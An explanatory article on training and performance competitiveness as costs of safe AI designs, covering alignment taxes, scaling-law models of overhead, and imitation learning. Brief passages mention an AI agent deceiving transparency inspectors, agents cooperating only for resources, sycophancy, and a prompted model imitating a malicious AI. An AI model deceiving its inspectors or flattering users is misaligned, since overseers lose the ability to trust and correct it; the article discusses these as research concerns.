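# Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness: two costs of a safe AI design

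## The two costs and where the distinction came from

Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness are two criteria for judging an alignment proposal, which is a plan for training and using an AI system so that it keeps doing what people want. Training competitiveness concerns any extra money, computing power or time a developer needs to follow the proposal rather than ignore it. Performance competitiveness concerns any ability the resulting system lacks compared with one built without the proposal. Evan Hubinger introduced the pair in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

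The comparison is with an unsafe rival, meaning the system that someone would build without the proposal's safety measures. It matters because an aligned system lowers the overall risk only if it affects what other developers do. A developer who builds nothing causes no catastrophe, but Hubinger rejects this "do nothing" proposal because other people would go on building AI and the danger would remain. An aligned system could show them how to build safe AI, be capable enough to help with further alignment research, or give its owners a large enough advantage to prevent the dangerous projects. A system that arrives far too late, or can do very little, is unlikely to do any of these.

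### Some training vocabulary

These systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers choose a way to score the network's behaviour. The score is called a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. They then run the network on sample cases and repeatedly adjust the parameters in whatever direction improves the score. This is called gradient descent.

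Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less data, that turns this general predictor into something like an assistant. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a network for its actions, which shifts it toward the actions that earn more reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is RL in which the reward comes from people's judgments of the outputs.

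Hubinger judges the safety of a proposal by its outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether people would like a system that pursued the objective its developers trained it on. Inner alignment concerns whether training will produce a system that pursues that objective. He explained the difference with a maze example in a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*. Suppose developers train a network to reach the end of mazes, and it learns to do so by searching through possible paths. They know it did well on the training mazes, but they don't know what it is searching for, which could be anything that coincided with reaching the end in those mazes.

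### Hubinger's definitions

Hubinger defines training competitiveness as whether a team or group of teams "with a reasonable lead" could implement the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". Performance competitiveness concerns the resulting system rather than the process of producing it, and is defined as whether the proposal, "if successful, would satisfy the use cases for advanced AI". In his example, people want artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, to fill certain niches in the economy, and the question is whether this system would fill them.

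Because the training standard is defined in terms of a developer's "lead", whether a proposal meets it depends on which developer uses it. Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival, and a safe training process takes eight months longer than the ordinary one. The developer still finishes four months ahead, so the proposal passes. The same proposal fails for a developer with a six-month lead. The standard is also fairly lenient, because a proposal can use up most of a lead and still meet it.

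The words "if successful" matter just as much in the definition of performance competitiveness. Hubinger assumes that alignment has worked and then considers how useful the resulting system would be. If a system does its job badly because training gave it the wrong goal, he already counts that failure under inner alignment.

The first proposal in his paper, reinforcement learning with transparency tools, shows how the criteria are used. Developers train an RL agent in an environment where honesty, cooperation and accepting human correction help it succeed, hoping to recreate whatever evolutionary pressures made humans cooperative. They might also reward it directly for following instructions. They then inspect the trained agent for deception or other dangerous behaviour using transparency tools, methods for working out what a network is computing internally. If they find any, they can discard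 the agent and start again.

Hubinger has doubts about safety under both headings. Agents might learn to follow instructions only because doing so gets them resources, or to cooperate with each other but not with people. He thinks the inspection could plausibly catch a system that had learned the wrong goal, but doubts it would catch one that was trying to fool the inspectors.

The training cost could be high. An RL agent has to generate its own experience, it learns comparatively little from each attempt, and complex environments are expensive to simulate. Language modelling avoids much of this cost because the text already exists. The cost rises further if the features that make the environment safe also make it harder to simulate. But Hubinger adds that if powerful AI turns out to need RL anyway, the comparison with cheap language modelling is irrelevant, because an unsafe rival would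 have to pay for RL too. More generally, only the training costs that a rival can avoid put the safe developer at a disadvantage. In 2020 he considered it an open question whether RL would be needed, and he noted that a system might instead learn to act toward goals by imitating humans.

Performance depends on what the environment can teach, such as whether its designers can reward good decision-making, good question-answering, the ability to learn new things, and perhaps fine motor control. A system trained in an environment that rewards little besides cooperation could be perfectly safe and still unable to do most of the work people want from AGI. The developers could enrich the environment to improve performance, but this would make training more expensive. Because of such trade-offs, some researchers doubt that the two costs are really separate.

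### Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness

The distinction came out of an exchange that began two months before Hubinger's paper. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post dated 30 March on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, was thinking about how aligned AI systems might lose out to unaligned ones whose makers were willing to cut corners. He had searched the AI Alignment Forum for the word "competitive" and found that writers usually meant performance, sometimes meant cost, and sometimes meant both at once. He proposed three terms:

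- A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems do.
- It is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less than its competitors to "build and/or operate".
- It is date-competitive to the extent that developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later.

He argued that which of them matters most depends on how the contest over AI plays out. One of his test cases was value learning, by which he meant training the most advanced systems available to have human values. He guessed that it would be cheap enough and sacrifice very little performance, but take a long time to get right. Someone who spoke only of "cost" could easily miss the delay.

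Hubinger answered in the comments under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*. He had recently been using a two-way split for alignment methods built on existing machine learning. "Training competitiveness" was the difficulty of training a system to succeed at its objective, and "objective competitiveness" was the usefulness of a system that did succeed at it. He thought the first term roughly covered Kokotajlo's cost and date together and the second roughly covered performance. He preferred two categories because they show whether a proposal that falls short needs a better training process or a stronger objective. The split also mirrored the one between inner and outer alignment. He said he might switch to "performance competitiveness" because readers could take "objective" as the opposite of "subjective".

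Kokotajlo liked the distinction but objected to treating "objective-competitive" and "performance-competitive" as equivalent. A system trained on an objective that would make it very capable can still perform badly if inner alignment fails and it pursues something else. Suppose developers train a network to find the shortest route through any maze, but it learns to head for a green marker that stood at the exit of every training maze. Although the objective is strong, the network will be useless in a maze without markers. It is therefore objective-competitive but performance-uncompetitive.

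Hubinger made the switch anyway, and his May paper uses "performance competitiveness" throughout. But the definition keeps the meaning of the older term because of the "if successful" clause, so Kokotajlo and Hubinger use the same words for slightly different things. Someone who tests a finished system and records its scores has measured performance in Kokotajlo's sense. To measure it in Hubinger's sense, the tester also has to know whether a poor score reflects the limits of the proposal or a training process that missed its target.

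Cost and date could reasonably be kept separate as well. In the same thread, Kokotajlo pointed out that some safety schemes are well specified but would take huge amounts of compute, while others need little compute but are so vague that they would take a lot of tweaking and cautious testing. More money helps pay for compute, but it may help much less with a scheme that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Hubinger puts both problems in a single category, which obscures this difference, although he measures them against a lead, which converts both into lost time.

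### Alignment taxes

A third vocabulary developed around the phrase "alignment tax". According to Wiktionary, its first attested use is in a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. The EA Forum's entry on the term lists Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* as background. Judging by its title, the essay's concern falls under what Hubinger later called training competitiveness.

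People now use "alignment tax" in a wide and a narrow sense. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses the wide sense, which covers any extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned alternative, including developer time, compute and lost performance. Machine-learning papers often use the term only for lost performance. Askell and colleagues, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), were concerned that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) uses the term for the forgetting of pretrained abilities during RLHF, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses it for a loss of capability. A finding of "no alignment tax" in such a paper therefore doesn't rule out extra developer time or compute in training.

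In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the broad sense of "alignment tax" into three. A performance tax is any loss of performance that alignment causes, compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, in researcher time, compute, and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

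Leike gave figures from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. His "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time he was writing, his team could reuse code and data to produce a fairly good model within three months. He warned against assuming that this improvement would continue, because he expected more capable models to need new alignment techniques, and the infrastructure for those was still under development.

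Leike's categories are close to Kokotajlo's, with development and time to deployment in place of cost and date. One difference is that Leike measures time to deployment from the end of pretraining, which suits methods like RLHF that developers apply to an existing model. A proposal that changed pretraining, for instance by removing whole subjects from the data, could therefore delay a developer by months without adding to the time-to-deployment tax.

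### Later names, and the problem of running costs

Hubinger renamed both terms in a 2021 post, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, in which he suggested that anyone with an alignment proposal should set out a "training story". The story has a training goal, a description of how the developers want the finished model to work inside, and a training rationale, the argument that training will produce such a model. Performance competitiveness became training goal competitiveness, and training competitiveness became training rationale competitiveness. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, kept these definitions but found the names hard to keep track of, so they shortened them to "performance competitiveness" and "implementation competitiveness".

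The 2023 definitions changed the standards as well as the names. A proposal now fails on implementation if it is significantly harder to carry out than competing alternatives, for example because of its compute or data requirements, and it fails on performance if other AI systems would easily outcompete the result. The first definition no longer mentions the developer's lead, and the second no longer mentions economic niches. Both now compare a proposal directly with its alternatives, so the result depends a good deal on which alternatives are considered. Hubinger and colleagues argue at one point that needing transparency tools does not count against their approach, because every other safe approach built on language models would need the same tools. This is reasonable when the alternatives are safe, but an unsafe competitor can skip the tools, so needing them is still a disadvantage in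 that comparison.

Running costs, the compute and labour that go into each use of a finished system, are classified inconsistently. Suppose a developer has a second model check every answer before a user sees it. For Kokotajlo, the extra expense lowers cost competitiveness, because his definition includes the cost of operating the system. He expected such costs to matter much less than the cost of creating it, however. Leike would count the expense as a performance tax, because he measures lost performance by the extra compute needed to recover it. If a model has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Hubinger and colleagues mention overhead in the "use" of their models while discussing implementation. The 2020 definitions do not specify where running costs belong, but performance is probably the closer fit, because a system that is too expensive to run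 will fill fewer economic niches.

| Vocabulary | Cost of producing the system | Usefulness of the result | Where running costs fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2020 | Cost and date competitiveness | Performance competitiveness | Cost |
| Hubinger's comment under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* | Training competitiveness | Objective competitiveness | Not stated |
| Hubinger, May 2020 | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness | Not stated; performance is the nearer fit |
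| Leike, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* | Development and time-to-deployment taxes | Performance tax | Performance |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2023 (2021 names in brackets) | Implementation (training rationale) competitiveness | Performance (training goal) competitiveness | Implementation |

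## When more training can close a performance gap

The main objection to Hubinger's distinction arises because developers can usually improve a system by training it more. If a safe system turns out slightly worse than its unsafe rival, its developers could call this a performance cost, or they could keep training until the system caught up and call the extra compute a training cost. A commenter on Hubinger's proposals argued that if more training always improves performance, the only quantity is how efficiently a method turns resources into performance. On this view, the distinction would make sense only if training stopped helping much after a certain point, and the commenter's impression was that this usually doesn't happen.

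Paul Christiano took a similar position in the comments under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*. He treated cost and performance as a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", because developers can usually trade one against the other continuously. He thought there were few exceptions. He pointed out that even with nuclear weapons, one can ask how much more it would cost to do the same damage by conventional bombing.

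One reply to the objection is that performance eventually levels off in most training setups. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games, improved quickly at first and then hardly at all, and it would have needed a better algorithm to go much further. But this only shows that an individual model's performance levels off. GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 partly because OpenAI paid to train a much larger network, so a developer whose model stops improving may be able to get better performance by training a larger one.

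Kokotajlo replied to Christiano that the value of performance relative to price depends on the situation. If AI agents gradually take over the economy, he suggested, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. In a struggle between factions that depends on clever strategy, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to one percent. This variation doesn't affect Christiano's overhead figure if the safe developer can match the rival's performance, since the compute needed to do so doesn't depend on how people will use the system. But if the developer can't close the whole gap, someone has to judge how much the remaining gap matters.

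### A model of the dispute

Language models follow scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the compute spent on training it. Let the unsafe rival's loss be

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

where C is training compute and A and a are positive constants. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the rival spent. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as C grows. The formula describes a whole family of models, with larger networks and more data at larger budgets, so it already allows for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

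Now suppose a safe method has the same floor but is less efficient, so that it needs k times the rival's compute to reach any given loss. If k is 3, the safe developer can match the rival's system at any scale by using three times as much compute. The objection is correct in this case, because describing the shortfall as lost performance at a fixed budget gives the same information as describing it as extra compute at a fixed performance.

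A method with a higher floor, E + d, behaves differently. Write R for the rival's reducible loss. If the safe developer spends k times as much as the rival, and the two curves are otherwise identical, the safe system's reducible loss is R·k^(−a). It matches the rival when

d + R·k^(−a) = R, which gives k = (1 − d/R)^(−1/a).

As d approaches R, the overhead k grows toward infinity. Once d equals R, the rival has reached the lowest loss that the safe method could approach, so no amount of training will close the gap.

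The following figures are for a hypothetical example in which a is 0.15 and the rival's reducible loss is 0.3 at its current scale.

| Rise in the floor (d) | k at the rival's present scale | k after the rival scales up 10 times | k after the rival scales up 100 times | Scale-up at which k becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4 | 6 | 15 | About 150,000 times |
| 0.1 | 15 | 70 | 1,500 | About 1,500 times |
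| 0.2 | 1,500 | 170 million | Infinite | About 15 times |
| 0.3 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Already reached |

In the row for 0.1, the safe developer could match the rival at the present scale with 15 times the rival's compute, which looks like a very high training cost. When the rival scales up tenfold, the safe developer needs 70 times the rival's new compute, or about 700 times the old amount. The multiple rises even though the safe method is no worse than before, because the rival has moved closer to a loss that the safe method can't reach.

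This suggests that a cost is a training cost if k stays roughly constant as both sides scale up, and a performance cost if k grows without limit. A single measurement of k can't distinguish the two, because an overhead of 15 is consistent with either.

A safe method with the same floor as its rival can also make k grow if it has a smaller exponent, because its loss then falls more slowly. If the rival's exponent is 0.15 and the safe method's is 0.12, k rises by a factor of about 1.8 each time the rival's compute rises tenfold. The safe developer can always catch up in principle, but needs an ever larger multiple of the rival's compute to do so. The test counts this as a performance cost, which seems right for developers who expect to keep scaling, even though the method has no performance ceiling.

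The test classifies costs but doesn't measure how serious they are. A constant overhead of 1,000 is a training cost that nobody could pay. A performance ceiling might be harmless if it lay above everything people wanted the system to do, at least by Hubinger's 2020 standard of filling economic niches. An infinite k also differs little in practice from a very large one. Christiano similarly advised comparing technologies in steps of about 10%, because spending a thousand times more is normally impossible. It is also hard to imagine what a technology would look like at that scale, since its designers would change so much.

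### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can already express changes in capability as amounts of training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares improvements that developers make after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. These improvements raise scores on different benchmarks, in different units, so the researchers converted each one into a "compute-equivalent gain". They took a model trained with compute C, measured its score after the improvement, and estimated C′, the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach that score without the improvement. The gain is C′/C. If an improved model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

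Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks. The researchers estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much training compute, so they put Toolformer's gain above 20. Some of the other improvements made every use of the model more expensive. Having a second model choose the best of 100 candidate answers gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

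The same arithmetic works for a safety measure that makes a system worse, in which case the gain is below 1, but it can give a misleading answer if there is a ceiling. One example is the illustrative method whose floor is 0.3 higher than the rival's. Trained with the rival's present compute, it does as well as an unsafe model trained with about a hundredth as much. No amount of compute would let the safe developer catch up, but the arithmetic implies that 100 times the rival's compute would be enough. With a floor 0.1 higher, it gives an overhead of about 7, when the true figure is 15. The calculation always produces a finite number because every safe system matches some smaller rival. To find k, the tester has to start from the rival's performance and estimate how much compute the safe method would need to reach it.

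Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments. Those results often allowed them to calculate only a lower bound, and they measured each gain at whatever scale the original researchers had used. The test depends on how the gains would change with more training compute, which they said was unclear.

### Does k stay constant?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the efficiency gain from better algorithms changes with compute. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, so they looked for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale.

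They found that the advantage of the Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, over the LSTM, an older type, grew with scale. They trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers were using in 2017, they estimated a gap of about 77 times. By contrast, a modern Transformer kept about the same advantage over an early-style one at every scale they tested, and so did Adam, a popular method of adjusting a network's parameters, over an older method.

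So both kinds of k occur in practice. If a safety technique worked only with LSTMs, a developer who used it would fall further behind with each increase in scale. If it ruled out only the later refinements to the Transformer, the developer would need more compute by a fairly steady factor. The models were tiny by current standards, with under 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also assumed the same floor for both types of network, but over a limited range, a higher floor for LSTMs could also produce a widening gap.

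Data on the largest models doesn't yet show how common the growing kind is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from models' benchmark results, assumes in its main analysis that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. An appendix considers algorithms that help more at larger scales, but leaves the size of this effect to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have found such a strong effect because developers were scaling up while they looked for algorithms, and so ended up with ones that favour large scales. If so, safety techniques that researchers develop and test only on small models may not have been selected to work well at large scales, and their overhead could grow when developers apply them to large models.

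If a safety measure is an extra stage of training, the compute it needs may grow more slowly than the compute for the rest, so overhead can also shrink as a share of the total. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) models the effort needed to hold a model to a fixed safety target as a power of model size. It reanalyses public data on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. For one family of text classifiers, the compute needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much adversarial training, which is a smaller share of total training compute if the total has grown tenfold. In a separate pilot, the estimated exponent for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was 0.89, but the paper classes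 that result as undetermined. These exponents don't measure whether a safe model does its job as well as an unsafe one, so its performance could still have a ceiling even if the overhead falls.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

The scaling laws for reinforcement learning make the two costs easier to see, because one of the formulas in use has a separate term for each. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) training language models, mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They fitted the share of held-out problems that a model solved to an S-shaped curve:

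P(C) = P₀ + (M − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

P₀ is the starting pass rate, and M is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If two recipes differ only in C_mid, k is constant and equals the ratio of their C_mid values. If they differ in M, the recipe with the lower ceiling can never match the other's best results.

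Khatri and colleagues found differences of both kinds. A setup that left fewer chips idle needed less training compute but reached about the same ceiling. In another comparison, the software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained it were computing slightly different probabilities. Doing the last step of that calculation at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of their final recipe suggested an error margin of about 0.02. According to the fitted curves, no amount of extra training would have brought the less precise version to a pass rate of 0.6.

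Some changes made early training less efficient but raised the performance the model could eventually reach. One was letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer instead of 14,000. A developer who compared the two limits on a small compute budget would have chosen the wrong one. Similarly, a safety measure's overhead in a short trial might be a poor guide to its effect on a full training run.

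It can be difficult to tell from early training data whether performance will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which performance rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the curves were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, but one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and that formula increasingly overestimated its scores.

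### What the loss curve leaves out

The model assumes that two systems with the same loss are equally useful, which is often false. Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people on average significantly preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. A developer who wants a helpful assistant would conclude that this alignment method saves a huge amount of training compute, while one who cares about those other benchmarks would see no benefit. Each task therefore has its own k, and the test has to use the performance that people care about.

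Even for one task, whether more training closes a gap can depend on how performance is measured. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often made a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Extra training would then close a gap on the first measure while widening it on the second. The second measure matters more to someone who can check answers automatically and needs only one that works.

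The model also treats a method as fixed, but researchers can change methods. A ceiling of 0.52 looked permanent on the fitted curve, but a small repair to the numerical precision raised it. Khatri and colleagues also found a much higher ceiling when they used a larger model. When they removed the components of their final recipe one at a time, most versions had similar ceilings, including the one without the precision repair. The ceiling depended on how the components worked together, so it shouldn't be attributed to a single one.

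This brings back the original objection in a stronger form, since a developer who could change anything about a method might never face a permanent ceiling. But a developer following an alignment proposal has to keep the features meant to make the system safe, because removing them would turn it into the unsafe rival. The relevant ceiling is the highest one developers can reach while keeping those features. Numerical precision has nothing to do with safety, so we learn little about a proposal from a ceiling caused by rounding errors.

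The imitative version of amplification is a clearer case. A human answers questions with the help of copies of a model, developers train the model to imitate the answers, and the process repeats. Hubinger explains that with unlimited data, network size and training time, the model would come to match an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. If some important task requires flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce, better training won't enable the model to do it, because the model is learning to match the tree. Developers could give it a more ambitious target, but the hope that the system will be safe depends on all of its guidance coming from humans.

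## Imitating human demonstrators

An imitative system learns to reproduce what human demonstrators do or write. This is attractive for safety mainly because developers know what behavior they are aiming for. People have long experience of how other people behave, and developers can choose whom to copy, whereas it is hard to foresee everything a system might do to earn a reward. Imitative systems can also be easier to train. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that showing a robot how to grasp an object is often easier than designing a reward for grasping. An imitator also doesn't have to explore by trial and error, so in practice it tends to need less data and to train more stably.

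Imitating humans is likely to limit a system's performance. A system that copied its demonstrators perfectly would do the job only as well as they do, so a rival system that could go beyond copying might overtake it. Rival developers usually start with imitation too, because pretraining teaches a language model to predict human text, but they go on to use reinforcement learning and the safe developer does not.

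### Errors that compound

On long tasks, an imitator may not even reach its demonstrators' level. The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, in which developers train a network to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation they encountered. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the network's errors can compound. Suppose a network is copying a careful driver and drifts toward the edge of the road. The driver never went there, so the training data has no examples of how to get back, and the network is likely to make another mistake.

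Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations the expert encounters, and each spoiled step lowers the score by at most 1. In a task of T steps, the network can score up to T²ε below the expert, because each step has a chance ε of starting a failure that spoils up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 1,000 steps, a network that recovered from each mistake immediately would spoil one step on average, while one that never recovered would spoil about 370.

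Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks do show this quadratic growth. In DAgger, their remedy, developers let the network act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reached, add the answers to the data, retrain the network and repeat. The loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. DAgger improves performance but raises the cost of training, because the expert has to remain available during training.

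Long tasks don't always cause this problem, even if the expert gives no further help. Foster and colleagues analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which developers commonly use for text and which penalises a network for giving the expert's action a low probability. They found that the network's shortfall needn't depend on T if two conditions hold. The total payoff must have a fixed range, as when a task simply succeeds or fails at the end. The same policy, or rule for choosing actions, must also apply at every step, so that a longer task doesn't give the network more to learn. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall is then at most of the order of

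R·log|Π| / n

where R is the range of the total payoff, |Π| is the number of policies the network could learn, and n is the number of demonstrations. If every step has its own payoff, R grows with T and the shortfall grows linearly. Quadratic growth can return if each step also needs a separate policy, or if the expert's choices are partly random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the total payoff had a fixed range, imitators fell no further behind their experts on longer tasks.

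This analysis assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers networks that can't, and finds that next-token prediction can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. In the worst case, no efficient method is likely to do much better. Human demonstrators are probably too complicated for a network to represent exactly, so the paper's assumption seems more realistic, although ordinary tasks may be much easier than the worst case.

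Physical control can be even harder to imitate. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study continuous actions such as steering angles, whereas a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens. They prove that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally settles after a disturbance. Some techniques popular in robotics, such as predicting several actions at a time, can avoid the problem in these stable systems. So can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. In 2020, Hubinger expected that imitating language would be competitive to train for cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

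### How an imitator can surpass its demonstrators

More data, a larger network or further help from the expert can reduce most of these errors, so they are largely a training cost. The demonstrators' ability looks more like a limit on performance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a simple version of this in *Transcendence*. If a model reproduces the average behaviour of a group of experts who all answer the same kinds of question, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's.

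But developers can change how the model chooses its output. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token with the probability it assigned. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely token, which amounts to taking a majority vote of the experts. Suppose several chess players each find the best move in some position 60% of the time, and their mistakes are spread over many other moves. A model trained on their games will find the best move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always near 0.

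Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three versions of a small network on human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500, but the 1500 model did not exceed 1500. The researchers think that the stronger players' moves were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random blunders, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 isn't just random blunders. In the common positions they examined, moves did vary less in the higher-rated games. They stress that they have shown only that a model can remove errors, and have no evidence that it could find solutions a human expert couldn't.

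Voting also fails when most people share a misconception. The model can still do well if it learns each subject mainly from those who understand it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this using invented facts and simulated experts. When each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. In another experiment, each expert specialised and knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. It might also combine their knowledge. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model could work out the founder's birthplace when neither expert could. In all these cases, the model can outperform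 the best individual demonstrator, but it is still limited by what the demonstrators know between them.

An imitator can also work faster than its demonstrators, and developers can run many copies of it. Speed and numbers may be enough for a lot of economic work, but they give the system no advantage over an unsafe rival, which can have both. The copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors than a vote among different people.

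Searching over an imitator's answers helps when someone can check them. If an imitator solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. More attempts require more compute per answer, and they don't help if the chance of success is zero. A demonstrator might well have written the best of ten candidate answers, but very heavy search weakens the case for safety because the best of a billion might be one that no demonstrator would ever write in practice.

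Developers can also prompt the model to predict a better author, for instance by presenting a question as the opening of a paper by a leading research group. This makes the model less likely to imitate careless writers, but it can match a better author only if it already has the ability and the prompt elicits it. Hubinger and colleagues tried to get the original GPT-3 to make a serious attempt at solving the alignment problem. Labelling the text as a technical report from an alignment organisation didn't seem to work, though they found it easier to get a serious attempt from InstructGPT. They also warn that asking for ever better authors is risky because, once AI systems reason better than people, a request for an exceptional reasoner makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, and that AI might be malicious.

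### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Go provided an early comparison between training with and without human demonstrations. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from human games and then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated a human champion. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives Elo ratings of 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version, and 5,185 for the fully trained AlphaGo Zero. On this scale, a player with a 200-point advantage has about a 75% chance of winning.

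This showed that a Go program could far exceed human ability without any human examples, though it wasn't a test of pure imitation, since the earlier programs also learned from self-play. Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won. Many jobs people want AI to do have no such simulator or scoring rule.

Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because software can often check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained language model. Developers usually add a stage in between, called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (a 2024 survey, since updated) reports that R1-Zero skipped this stage and received rewards only for correct answers and the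 required format. The model still began checking its own work, reconsidering mistakes and trying other strategies.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero's reasoning as strong but hard to read, with different languages mixed together. To fix this, DeepSeek brought demonstrations back for its next model, R1, training it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, it also rewarded consistent language. The human-style examples therefore seem to have contributed more to readability than to reasoning ability. DeepSeek later fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers. Imitation loses much of its appeal for safety when a model learns from a machine's answers, because the target is no longer known human behaviour.

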